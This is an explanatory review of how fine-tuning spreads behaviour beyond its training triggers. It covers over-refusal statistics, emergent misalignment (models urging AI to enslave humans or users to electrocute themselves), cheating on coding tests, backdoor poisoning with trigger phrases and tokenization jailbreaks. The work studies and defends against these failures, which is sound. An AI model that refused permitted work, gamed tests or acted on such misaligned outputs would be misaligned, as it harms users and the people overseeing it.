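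Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so we can only guess what caused these failures. Murray and colleagues could look for causes in Tülu 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released all of the model's data.

| Accidental trigger | Pattern in the training data | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | 85% of the uses of "elucidate" came from one coding dataset | Writes code when nobody asked for it |
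| LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics | LaTeX appeared in 23% of prompts in one maths dataset and 0.07% in the others; 65% of that dataset's responses used a Python tool | Invents results from a tool it can't use |
| The layout of data-extraction tasks | These tasks asked for answers such as "YES" or "No" | Answers logic questions without working through them |
| "When did X invent Y?" | About 250 examples corrected a false claim in this form | Denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |

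Experiments tested several of these links. Adding LaTeX to maths problems without changing their meaning increased the model's use of the Python tool by 50% and lowered its accuracy. Putting 1,500 logic questions into the data-extraction layout shortened the model's answers by 70% on average and cut accuracy by 14%. The new layout hardly affected Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, so the questions had not become much harder.

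For the invention questions, Murray and colleagues also trained new models on altered data. When the data contained fewer corrections of false claims, or more properly answered questions about real inventions, the models denied fewer true facts and still rejected over 90% of the false claims. This is stronger evidence than finding a pattern in the data that matches the behaviour, because it shows that changing the data changes the behaviour.

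Murray and colleagues found the accidental triggers they measured in all three sizes of Tülu 3 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), which were fine-tuned on the same supervised data. The smallest model picked them up most consistently. Later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the triggered behaviours and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

It is harder to say how often ordinary users run into such failures. When Murray and colleagues searched for unjustified refusals, all 75 of the prompts they kept for GPT-5.1 produced one, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily a search can find failures, because the tool keeps the prompts that best produce them. Still, most of the prompts the researchers retested led to failures at rates in the tens of percent even after rewording, so the failures were not one-off accidents.

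Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models. Tülu 3 was less likely to deny true facts when the conversation had earlier turns, even if those turns were training examples in which it rejected false claims. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the behaviour for short, standalone questions, so any extra text made the prompt less like the training examples. An assistant that learned from single-message conversations to ask for confirmation before deleting could similarly fail to ask late in a long working session.

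### Refusals that attach to harmless words

Refusal training closely parallels the deletion example because it also teaches a model to hold back on certain requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests, such as one about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents. They then used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each request, so the filing-cabinet request became a question about getting documents out of a cabinet legally and securely.

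Before fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.63% of these harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused 100%. This is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because a model trained only to refuse may refuse almost anything. A more useful test added ordinary requests with helpful answers to the training data. The model then refused 71.37% of the harmless requests, and 45.38% when Xue and colleagues rewrote them to be less like the originals. Harmless words from the training data had evidently become part of the trigger.

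If so, helpful answers to requests with the same harmless wording should work especially well as a remedy, and they did. Using 248 of these in place of about 22,000 general examples reduced the model's refusals of school maths problems from 95.75% to 0.99%. The model also answered somewhat more harmful requests, with the share rising from 1.36% to 7.95% on one test.

### Signs of an over-literal lesson about deletion

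The clearest sign would be that the assistant changes its behaviour when the wording of a request changes but the consequences don't. It might ask before acting on "delete the old reports" but act without asking on "get rid of the old reports" or the same request in French. The boundary may look arbitrary, as it did with Haiku's sums, so asking correctly on a few paraphrases is weak evidence that the assistant understands why it should ask. If it asks far less often when requests copied from the training data are slightly altered, that would suggest it has learned something close to the exact strings.

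Unnecessary confirmation questions are just as informative. The assistant might ask for permission when no deletion is about to happen but the user mentions the word, as in asking what the Delete key does or saying "don't delete anything, just list the files". If it also asks before renaming a file, the trigger may be something else that the training conversations shared, such as a file path or folder name.

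A behaviour that has stuck to its trigger would persist when the instructions change. Suppose a company's system prompt says that users have already approved the removal of temporary files. An assistant that still asks about each one may be reacting to the file task and ignoring the prompt, much as the classifier did when asked about French users. The same assistant could follow new instructions in a conversation about calendars, so a test there would show little about whether it follows them in file tasks.

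The content of the question can also reveal the problem. Tülu 3 ended many maths answers with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that accompanied 93% of the two-part maths problems in its training data. An assistant that learned a confirmation question in a similar way might ask "Are you sure you want to permanently delete this?" before paying an invoice, so the user would be confirming the wrong action.

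## When the behaviour spreads beyond the trigger

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on prompts that have almost nothing in common with the training data. In the best-known example, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study's publication in *Nature*, reports that GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning but did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model.

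Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. When they asked for the model's philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. It also told users to electrocute themselves and recommended violence as a way to make money quickly, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. By convention, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

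The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the training prompts placed it in a harmless educational context. *TAME* (2026) recounts that the wider misalignment then mostly did not appear. So flawed code alone doesn't explain the spread, and the context in which the assistant supplied it also mattered.

Later experiments produced the same effect with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. The insecure-code models were often incoherent, which made it hard to tell bad intentions from general damage. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used new training data that raised the share of coherent answers from 67% to 99%. The effect appeared in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest kind, was enough to cause it.

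Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the misalignment came from the content of the answers, not from fine-tuning on the topic. They also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. An overall rate such as 20% is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do wrong, and it also depends on the questions, the judge and the thresholds.

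### Harmless data that changes unrelated answers

Behaviour can spread beyond the trigger even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asked for the name of a bird species and the assistant gave a name that was common in the 19th century but is no longer used. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century. Its answers included the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

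Other small datasets had similar effects. A model that learned the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model learned to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

Such changes may not show up in the training loss. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to answer as different US presidents depending on a number in the prompt. With some random seeds but not others, the model could also do this for presidents left out of training. In the successful runs, accuracy on these presidents jumped from chance to 100% during the second pass through the data, without any matching change in the training loss.

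In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used data closer to what a company might choose. They wrote 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. The answers were in dry academic prose, didn't mention parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on each set, they had a judge model score its answers on other topics from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

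Training on right-leaning economics moved the average answer 0.186 to the right, and training on left-leaning economics moved it 0.168 to the left. Answers shifted on topics such as criminal justice and the environment, and even on holidays and food. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved. Training on just 50 workplace questions, with answers that stressed structural causes and the affected employee's point of view, shifted answers 0.152 to the left.

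Some of the changes don't look like a consistent ideology. In questions about physical directions, the original model chose options such as "right" and "clockwise" 47% of the time, compared with 54% for the right-leaning model and 42% for the left-leaning model, perhaps because the words themselves have become linked. On leading questions meant to draw out extreme views, the right-leaning model became more extreme on both the hard-right set (from 0.09 to 0.28) and the hard-left set (from 0.11 to 0.31). It may have become more willing to say extreme things in general.

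Changing the tone of the training data can be enough to shift a model's behaviour on other topics. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food-safety answers in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing their content. A model fine-tuned on these answers pushed back less against users' dangerous delusions, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. It also sounded more credulous on the control questions, so part of the measured change may be stylistic.

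The size of these effects depends on the model and the test. In Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, the economics shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an external opinion survey, GPT-4.1's score moved only slightly, from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training. Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the spread unevenly. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten categories outside economics, while the right-leaning model differed significantly in only two.

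Graham and colleagues also put five training examples into the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. On economics, this moved the model nearly as far as fine-tuning did. On other topics, the answers often moved in the same direction but by much less. A developer can use this method as a quick preview of what fine-tuning might change. But fine-tuning may still shift answers on topics where the prompt has no effect, as it sometimes did here.

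### Goblins from one personality setting

Unwanted behaviour also spread in OpenAI's own products. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin".

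During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used one reward to encourage the Nerdy style and applied it only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, so that prompt was the trigger. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. As creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The rate without the prompt could still be much lower, because it started from a smaller base.

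The habit could also spread through reused outputs. OpenAI used some of its models' outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and it found many creature words in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Reusing a model's outputs as training data can therefore spread a behaviour beyond its trigger, even if the original training confined it to that trigger.

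### When good behaviour spreads

Spread can also be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on realistic conversations designed to test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and awareness of risk. They were partly following up on a surprising earlier observation that rewarding good behaviour in health conversations improved a model's conduct elsewhere.

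Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with the new conversations, which covered 15 traits in 12 fields. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. They trained a baseline model for the same length of time on the standard mixture alone. On held-out conversations of the new kind, the baseline scored 0.406 and the new model scored 0.607. The new model also did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 evaluations and got significantly worse on three.

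A stricter experiment used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and was significantly worse on one. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a test of general misalignment rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on the new conversations without those about health and science still improved on health evaluations.

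The improvement depended on the reward, not just the conversations. With the original reward, the model improved on seven of ten representative evaluations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the multi-field conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, it did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

The training also made the model more cautious. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday chat, compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the new model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations. But the deletion training could cause a similar problem on a larger scale than the increase in everyday chat, with the assistant asking for confirmation too often.

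Training on good behaviour may also limit the later spread of bad behaviour. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model with the multi-field training scored 0.08 lower on the general misalignment test, while a comparison model scored 0.36 lower. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the ordinary 95% of the first model's training could account for the difference.

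This is encouraging for a developer who can train in only one field. But although the health conversations were narrow in topic, they rewarded beneficial behaviour in whatever situation the user described. The deletion conversations are narrower, because they reward only asking for confirmation in a single kind of task, and an assistant could do that perfectly without learning anything about risk.

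### A general change may be easier to learn

The bird data fits at least two rules. The model could behave as if it were the 19th century all the time, or only when asked for a bird. As with the deletion rules, which one it learns depends on the prior. Betley and colleagues speculate that GPT-4.1's pretraining favours the general rule because it included many texts by 19th-century speakers and none by someone who sounds Victorian only when talking about birds.

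Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, measured the difference between two such solutions for bad medical advice. They first had to produce a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. What worked was a penalty on changes in the model's behaviour in other fields:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}$$

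Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The result shows that a model can represent the narrow solution, but training without the penalty produces the general one.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency:** for the same parameter norm, meaning the same overall size of change to the weights, the general solution reduced the training loss more.
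- **Stability:** when they disturbed the learned change slightly, the training loss suffered less under the general solution.
- **Influence on earlier knowledge:** for the same parameter norm, the general solution had more effect on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

A small invented example shows why efficiency would matter. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is $f = 3b + cm$, where $m$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. The weight $b$ affects every answer, and $c$ affects only medical ones. The factor of 3 represents a general tendency that pretraining has made easy to strengthen. Both weights start at 0, and training has to raise $f$ to 1 on medical questions.

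| Solution | $b$ | $c$ | Size of weight change | $f$ on medical questions | $f$ on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| General only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.9 |

The narrow solution requires three times as much change as the general one. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the training examples, so it puts 90% of the change into the general tendency, even though every example was medical.

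If the general solution is easier to reach, different training schedules should tend to reach it too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several patterns of rising and falling learning rates. No run was clearly better aligned than another while fitting the training data at least as well. Changing the learning rate is a fairly mild intervention, though, so some other method could still reach a narrow solution.

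The explanation also predicts that a narrowly misaligned model would drift towards general misalignment if training continued without the penalty. But in the invented example, the narrow solution already fits the data perfectly, so gradient descent would not change it. The model would drift only if the fit were imperfect or if training also favoured smaller weights.

Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not used them to predict how fine-tuning on a new dataset will generalise. The measures also do not show what the general solution consists of.

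### Training may bring out a persona

OpenAI proposes that fine-tuning strengthens a character, or persona, that the model learned from its pretraining text. Its researchers looked for such a persona in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature became notably more active after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story.

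If this feature causes the misalignment, changing its activity directly should change the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that increasing it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it made misaligned models behave better. Reducing it removed nearly all of the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but less from one trained on bad legal advice. Increasing it enough to cause misalignment sometimes made the answers incoherent, so this method only crudely reproduces the effect of fine-tuning.

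Soligo and colleagues found a similar shared pattern in open models. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on aligned responses from its average on misaligned ones to get a direction associated with misalignment. The directions from models trained on different subjects had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Removing a direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in the others.

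A persona would account for the educational control in the insecure-code experiment. A teacher who demonstrates a security flaw to a class has good intentions, while a programmer who slips one into a customer's software probably doesn't. It would also explain why the tone of accurate food-safety advice affected answers about medicine and history. How the deletion assistant asks might then matter as much as when it asks. Conversations that portray a sensible colleague could lead it to ask sensible questions about payments, while a nervous colleague could lead it to ask about everything.

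Another possible explanation is that harmful fine-tuning erases the model's safety training. OpenAI's results suggest this is not the full explanation, because emergent misalignment also appeared in models without safety training. Zhang and colleagues did find that fine-tuned models tended to behave badly on the same questions where the pretrained model had scored badly, but the correlation was only about 0.3.

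A single evil persona doesn't explain all the evidence either. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour showed different patterns of it. OpenAI itself found several persona features, though the one described above had the strongest effect. With enough personas to choose from, the explanation could fit almost any result after the fact. It is more useful when researchers identify the persona before they test the model.

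OpenAI also found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the insecure-code model back to 0% misalignment, which would make sense if training had switched between personas the model already had. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found equally quick recovery, but most of this came from a difference in length between the aligned and misaligned responses. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. OpenAI's result may not have the same flaw, but anyone testing for recovery should check that response length isn't the cause.

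### Tokens that every conversation shares

A question about birds and a question about recent inventions have few words in common, but an assistant receives both inside the same chat template. The template is a set of special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends, often with a standard system prompt. Zhao and colleagues' Piggyback Hypothesis is that a behaviour learned in one field can spread to others through these shared tokens.

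Loos and Eberle (2026) ran an independent test in *KV-Cache Patching*. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses when it writes later tokens. They copied this store, the KV cache, from a fine-tuned model into the original model and let the original write the answer, then did the reverse. If the fine-tuned behaviour depends on how the model reads the prompt, it should move with the cache.

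Many fine-tuned behaviours moved with the cache. When the original Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answers using the complete cache from a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.8% of them were misaligned, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and zero for the original with its own cache. Giving the fine-tuned model the original's cache removed most of its misalignment. Always answering in German also moved with the cache, but skills such as extracting data into a fixed format generally did not.

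Loos and Eberle then replaced the cache one token at a time. The biggest changes came from a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat template, especially the last token before the answer, while the user's own words usually mattered much less. The influential tokens were identical in every training example, so fine-tuning may attach a behaviour to them, which would make it available in any conversation with the same template. Zhao and colleagues have used this idea to develop a training method that limits changes at particular tokens.

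These experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and mostly one LoRA set-up. With a higher learning rate or full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model seemed to depend less on its cache. Shared tokens may therefore be a common but not necessary route for a behaviour to spread.

### Overlapping gradients

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, offer a more general explanation that doesn't depend on personas or even on language. A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect a model's output. If the gradients for the training examples overlap with those for other inputs, learning the examples must change the other outputs too. Under certain conditions, Awasthi and colleagues proved a lower limit on that change:

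$$\text{Spill} \ge c'\left(\frac{\gamma_{\text{ov}}\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\alpha\,\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\text{Spill}$ | Half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a chosen set of other inputs |
| $\lVert r_0\rVert$ | Size of the gap, before fine-tuning, between the model's outputs on the training examples and the desired ones |
| $\sigma_{\max}$ | The most that the training outputs can change for each unit of movement in the weights |
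| $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$ | Tangent-space overlap: the least that the other outputs change, on a root-mean-square average, for each unit of movement in any direction in the tangent space |
| $\alpha$ | A scaling factor for the outputs, which can be set to 1 |
| $c'$ | A fixed positive constant |

The tangent space is the set of directions you can make by combining the training examples' gradients. Gradient descent at first moves the weights only in these directions, and it stays close to them if the weights don't move far. To close the gap $\lVert r_0\rVert$, the weights have to move at least about $\lVert r_0\rVert / (\alpha\sigma_{\max})$. Each unit of that movement changes the other outputs by at least $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$. Multiplying the distance by $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$ gives the quantity in brackets.

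In the earlier example $f = 3b + cm$, the gap and $\alpha$ are both 1. The gradient for a medical question is $(3, 1)$, so $\sigma_{\max}$ is its length, $\sqrt{10}$ or about 3.16, and the weights must move by 0.32. The gradient for any other question is $(3, 0)$, which gives an overlap of about 2.85. Multiplying the overlap by the distance moved gives a limit of 0.9, which equals the change on other questions in the table. If the general weight $b$ had no effect, the overlap and the limit would both be zero.

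Keeping the weights close to their original values doesn't prevent spillover, because even a small movement in a shared direction can have a large effect. In experiments with linear and simple non-linear models, Awasthi and colleagues found that gradient overlap predicted spillover and input similarity did not. A developer who tests only on prompts that resemble the training data could therefore miss the largest changes.

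The proof assumes squared error, whereas language models normally train on the loss given at the start of this article. It also assumes few training examples, smooth gradients and small weight changes. The limit weakens as the number of examples grows, because $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$ is then a minimum over more directions. The limit applies only to the size of a change, so a developer can't use it to predict whether the assistant will become more careful or more reckless with payments.

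Zhang and colleagues found related evidence in large language models, although they measured internal activity rather than gradients. Fine-tuning shifted the model's activity on training and test prompts in similar directions, and the shifts were more alike for test prompts whose activity had already overlapped more with that of the training prompts. Activity before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation across questions in how well aligned the model's answers were afterwards.

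### Where the explanations agree and differ

All four explanations could be true of the same model. A persona from pretraining could be the general solution that is easiest to strengthen, as $b$ was in the example. The change could take effect mainly at the chat template's tokens. Those tokens appear in every conversation, which could be one reason the gradients for unrelated prompts overlap.

Under both the efficiency and overlap explanations, limiting how far the weights move is a poor defence, because the general solution needs less movement than the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues' penalty worked because it acted on the model's outputs in other fields. Its success doesn't contradict the proof by Awasthi and colleagues, which applies to training on the narrow examples alone.

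A persona explains the result of the educational control better than token overlap does. The chat template is the same whether the training prompts ask for insecure code for a class or for a customer. The shared tokens could spread a behaviour to other conversations in either case, so they don't explain why only one version led to widespread misalignment. A persona does, because the two versions imply different intentions. Token overlap allows for a difference, since different prompts produce different gradients, but it doesn't predict which version will be worse.

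Other results are harder to attribute to a persona. Economics training made a model more likely to choose "right" over "left" at a fork in the road, though a political persona would have no reason to do so. Overlapping gradients for the two senses of "right" would be enough to cause this. Either explanation could account for the goblins. A playful persona might like such metaphors, but rewarding particular words could also have made those words more likely everywhere.

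Changing the chat template after fine-tuning would help distinguish the explanations. The behaviour should weaken if it depends on the exact template tokens, but persist if the model has adopted a persona that isn't tied to the template. As Domingues and colleagues point out, the evidence for each explanation comes from a different combination of data, models and training methods, so the existing results can't show which explanation matters most.

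## Choosing how many triggers and how varied

Suppose the developer of the file-editing assistant can pay for 3,000 training conversations. All of them could be requests to delete a file, or they could cover 30 kinds of irreversible action with 100 conversations each. Those 30 kinds could all destroy data, like emptying a bin or dropping a database table, or they could be as different as bank transfers and public posts.

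The developer chooses the number of examples, the number of distinct triggers, and the distance between triggers, meaning how much they differ in features a model might pick up, such as wording, tools or consequences. Many experiments change two of these at once, so an effect attributed to more triggers may come from more examples.

### More examples from the same prompts

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, reduced the number of distinct prompts while keeping the number of examples fixed. They were working on a weakness in safety training: a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the same text is split into unusual tokens. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to respond to unusual tokenizations of a prompt as it had responded to the normal one. Because a text can be split in a huge number of ways, they could replace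 the missing prompts with extra tokenizations of the remaining ones.

| Training data | Harmful answers, new prompts like those in training | Harmful answers, prompts from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 32.4% |
| All the prompts | 2.2% | 16.1% |
| One eighth of the prompts, with extra versions | 20.6% | 39.9% |
| One eighth of the prompts, no extra versions | 6.0% | 17.8% |

Adding extra versions did not make up for having fewer prompts, and with so few prompts it made the model worse. With a half or a quarter of the prompts, the rate on new prompts like those in training was 5–7%, whether or not Wolf and colleagues added versions. All the models had closed most of the gap between their responses to normal and unusual versions, so measuring that gap would not have revealed the problem.

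The result comes from one run per condition, and adding versions also gave the normal version less weight in the loss. Another training method, matching the model's internal activity instead of its outputs, left the rate at 1.3% whether it used all the prompts or an eighth of them. But the assistant's developer trains on outputs, so the less encouraging result is probably more relevant. Thousands of rewordings of the same few deletion requests may add very little.

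In the same study, a larger model, OLMo 2 7B, gave fewer harmful answers when it was trained on more unusual versions. Training on mildly unusual versions reduced harmful answers from 40.0% to 16.5%, and training on very unusual ones reduced them to 2.0%.

Extra examples can also do harm. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, using 5,400 coding examples. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both random seeds. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it did. The remaining examples taught them little more about the task but spread the bad behaviour beyond coding. Each model saw each example once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new examples from that of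 more training steps.

Spreading a fixed budget over as many triggers as possible isn't always best either. *Facts in Stats* (2025), a study of pretraining, tested whether models could recall facts in sentence templates that had not been paired with those facts in training. The most diverse data gave the best results, but only with enough training. With a small training budget, intermediate diversity did better. The best level may differ for fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already knows a great deal, but 1,000 triggers with three conversations each would be a risky use of the developer's budget.

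### Nearby triggers form one region

The clearest experiment on distance comes from a paper on data poisoning, *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In a small share of the examples, they paired the phrase "James Bond" with the wrong label. They then measured how often a phrase made the model give that label. The baseline is about 20%, the rate for "Tom Jerry", a phrase they never used as a trigger.

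They first trained models on three unrelated triggers together: "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". The triggers hardly interfered with one another. In Llama 3.2 3B, "James Bond" worked 89.5% of the time when it was the only trigger and 88.2% of the time alongside the other two. The rate for "Tom Jerry", which was not one of the three, stayed at about 21%, so training on three names did not make the model react to names in general.

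In the main experiment, the extra triggers resembled "James Bond". A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. Sivapiromrat and colleagues looked up the 100 tokens closest to "James" and the 100 closest to "Bond", and combined them into companion phrases such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". They sorted the companions into close (ranks 1–10), middling (11–50) and distant (51–100), and trained a separate model with each group. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

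| Test phrase | "James Bond" alone | Close companions | Middling companions | Distant companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| "James" | 42.7% | 70.9% | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| "Bond" | 40.8% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| "James" and "Bond", one word apart | 74.3% | 89.1% | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 words apart | 43.7% | 86.4% | 65.3% | 45.7% |

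Companions made almost no difference to the full phrase, which already worked well, but close ones made a large difference to incomplete or stretched versions. The other two models showed the same pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the rate for "James" was 49.9% with no companions, 80.1% with close ones and 53.5% with distant ones.

The rate for "James" probably rose because each trained phrase also makes the behaviour more likely for phrases near it. "James" is near "Jim" and "John", so their effects add up and the separate triggers merge into one region. A distant companion makes the behaviour more likely for other phrases instead. The extra training examples that came with each companion can't explain the rise, because distant companions brought extra examples too and left the rate for "James" almost unchanged.

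The experiment doesn't show that a developer should choose similar triggers, for three reasons. First, the test phrases were pieces of the original trigger, so the experiment tested whether the model responded to parts of a familiar phrase, not whether it recognised new members of a category. Second, the phrases shared no meaning that called for the wrong label. A model can connect a deletion with a payment because neither can be undone, but nothing comparable connects "James Bond" with "John Land". Third, even the distant companions weren't very distant, because they came from the 100 nearest neighbours of each word in Llama 3.2's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

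The experiment suggests that training the assistant on close triggers, such as "delete", "erase" and "get rid of", should make it less sensitive to how a user words a deletion. It gives no reason to expect that this training would improve the assistant's behaviour with payments.

### Why unrelated triggers can help more

Extending the earlier log-odds example shows how number and distance can combine. In that example, training on deletions raised the log-odds of asking by 8.5. The gain was split between features specific to deletions and irreversibility, and only the part from irreversibility carried over to other actions.

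Now suppose there are $n$ triggers with nothing in common except irreversibility. Each trigger's own features gain strength only from that trigger's examples, but irreversibility gains strength from all of them. If each trigger's own features receive one unit of the gain, irreversibility supplies $nq$ units, where $q$ measures how readily the model learns it compared with the features of a single trigger. The share that carries over to a new kind of irreversible action is

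$$s_n = \frac{nq}{1 + nq}$$

Setting $q$ to one quarter gives a share of one fifth for a single trigger, as in one row of the earlier table.

If all the triggers destroy data, they share a second feature that a public post lacks. Suppose this feature accounts for half of each trigger's own unit. It then gains from every example too, and the share becomes

$$s_n = \frac{nq}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{n}{2} + nq}$$

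The table shows how often the assistant would ask before publishing a post, an action not included in its training, once it asks before each trained action 99% of the time.

| Distinct triggers | Unrelated triggers | Triggers that all destroy data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 15% |
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
| 8 | 85% | 22% |
| 16 | 95% | 24% |

The right-hand column never rises above 26%, however many ways of destroying data the developer adds. Two unrelated triggers are enough to reach that figure. The numbers are invented, and a real model's features don't separate this neatly, but the difference between the columns doesn't depend on the exact values. Adding triggers stops helping when they all share a feature that the rest of the category lacks.

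### Varying the feature that misleads

In an early demonstration of this, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The levels varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

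Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this mistake, because "go right" then sometimes missed the coin. Thousands of levels with different layouts and obstacles had not prevented it, since "go right" worked in all of them.

*CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin was placed at random, the agent got it in 59% of levels, and it may have reached some of those coins only because they were on its way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level. That agent learned to find coins anywhere. The training positions didn't need to cover the whole level, as long as they varied enough for the coin to predict the reward better than the wall at the end did.

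How much variety is enough depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, and gradually enlarged the area in the top right corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer always worked.

A 2021 theorem suggests counting the misleading features too. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied invariant learning, in which the training data come from several environments and the learner looks for a predictor that works equally well in all of them. They proved that, for a linear model, this method reliably discards misleading features only if there are more environments than misleading features.

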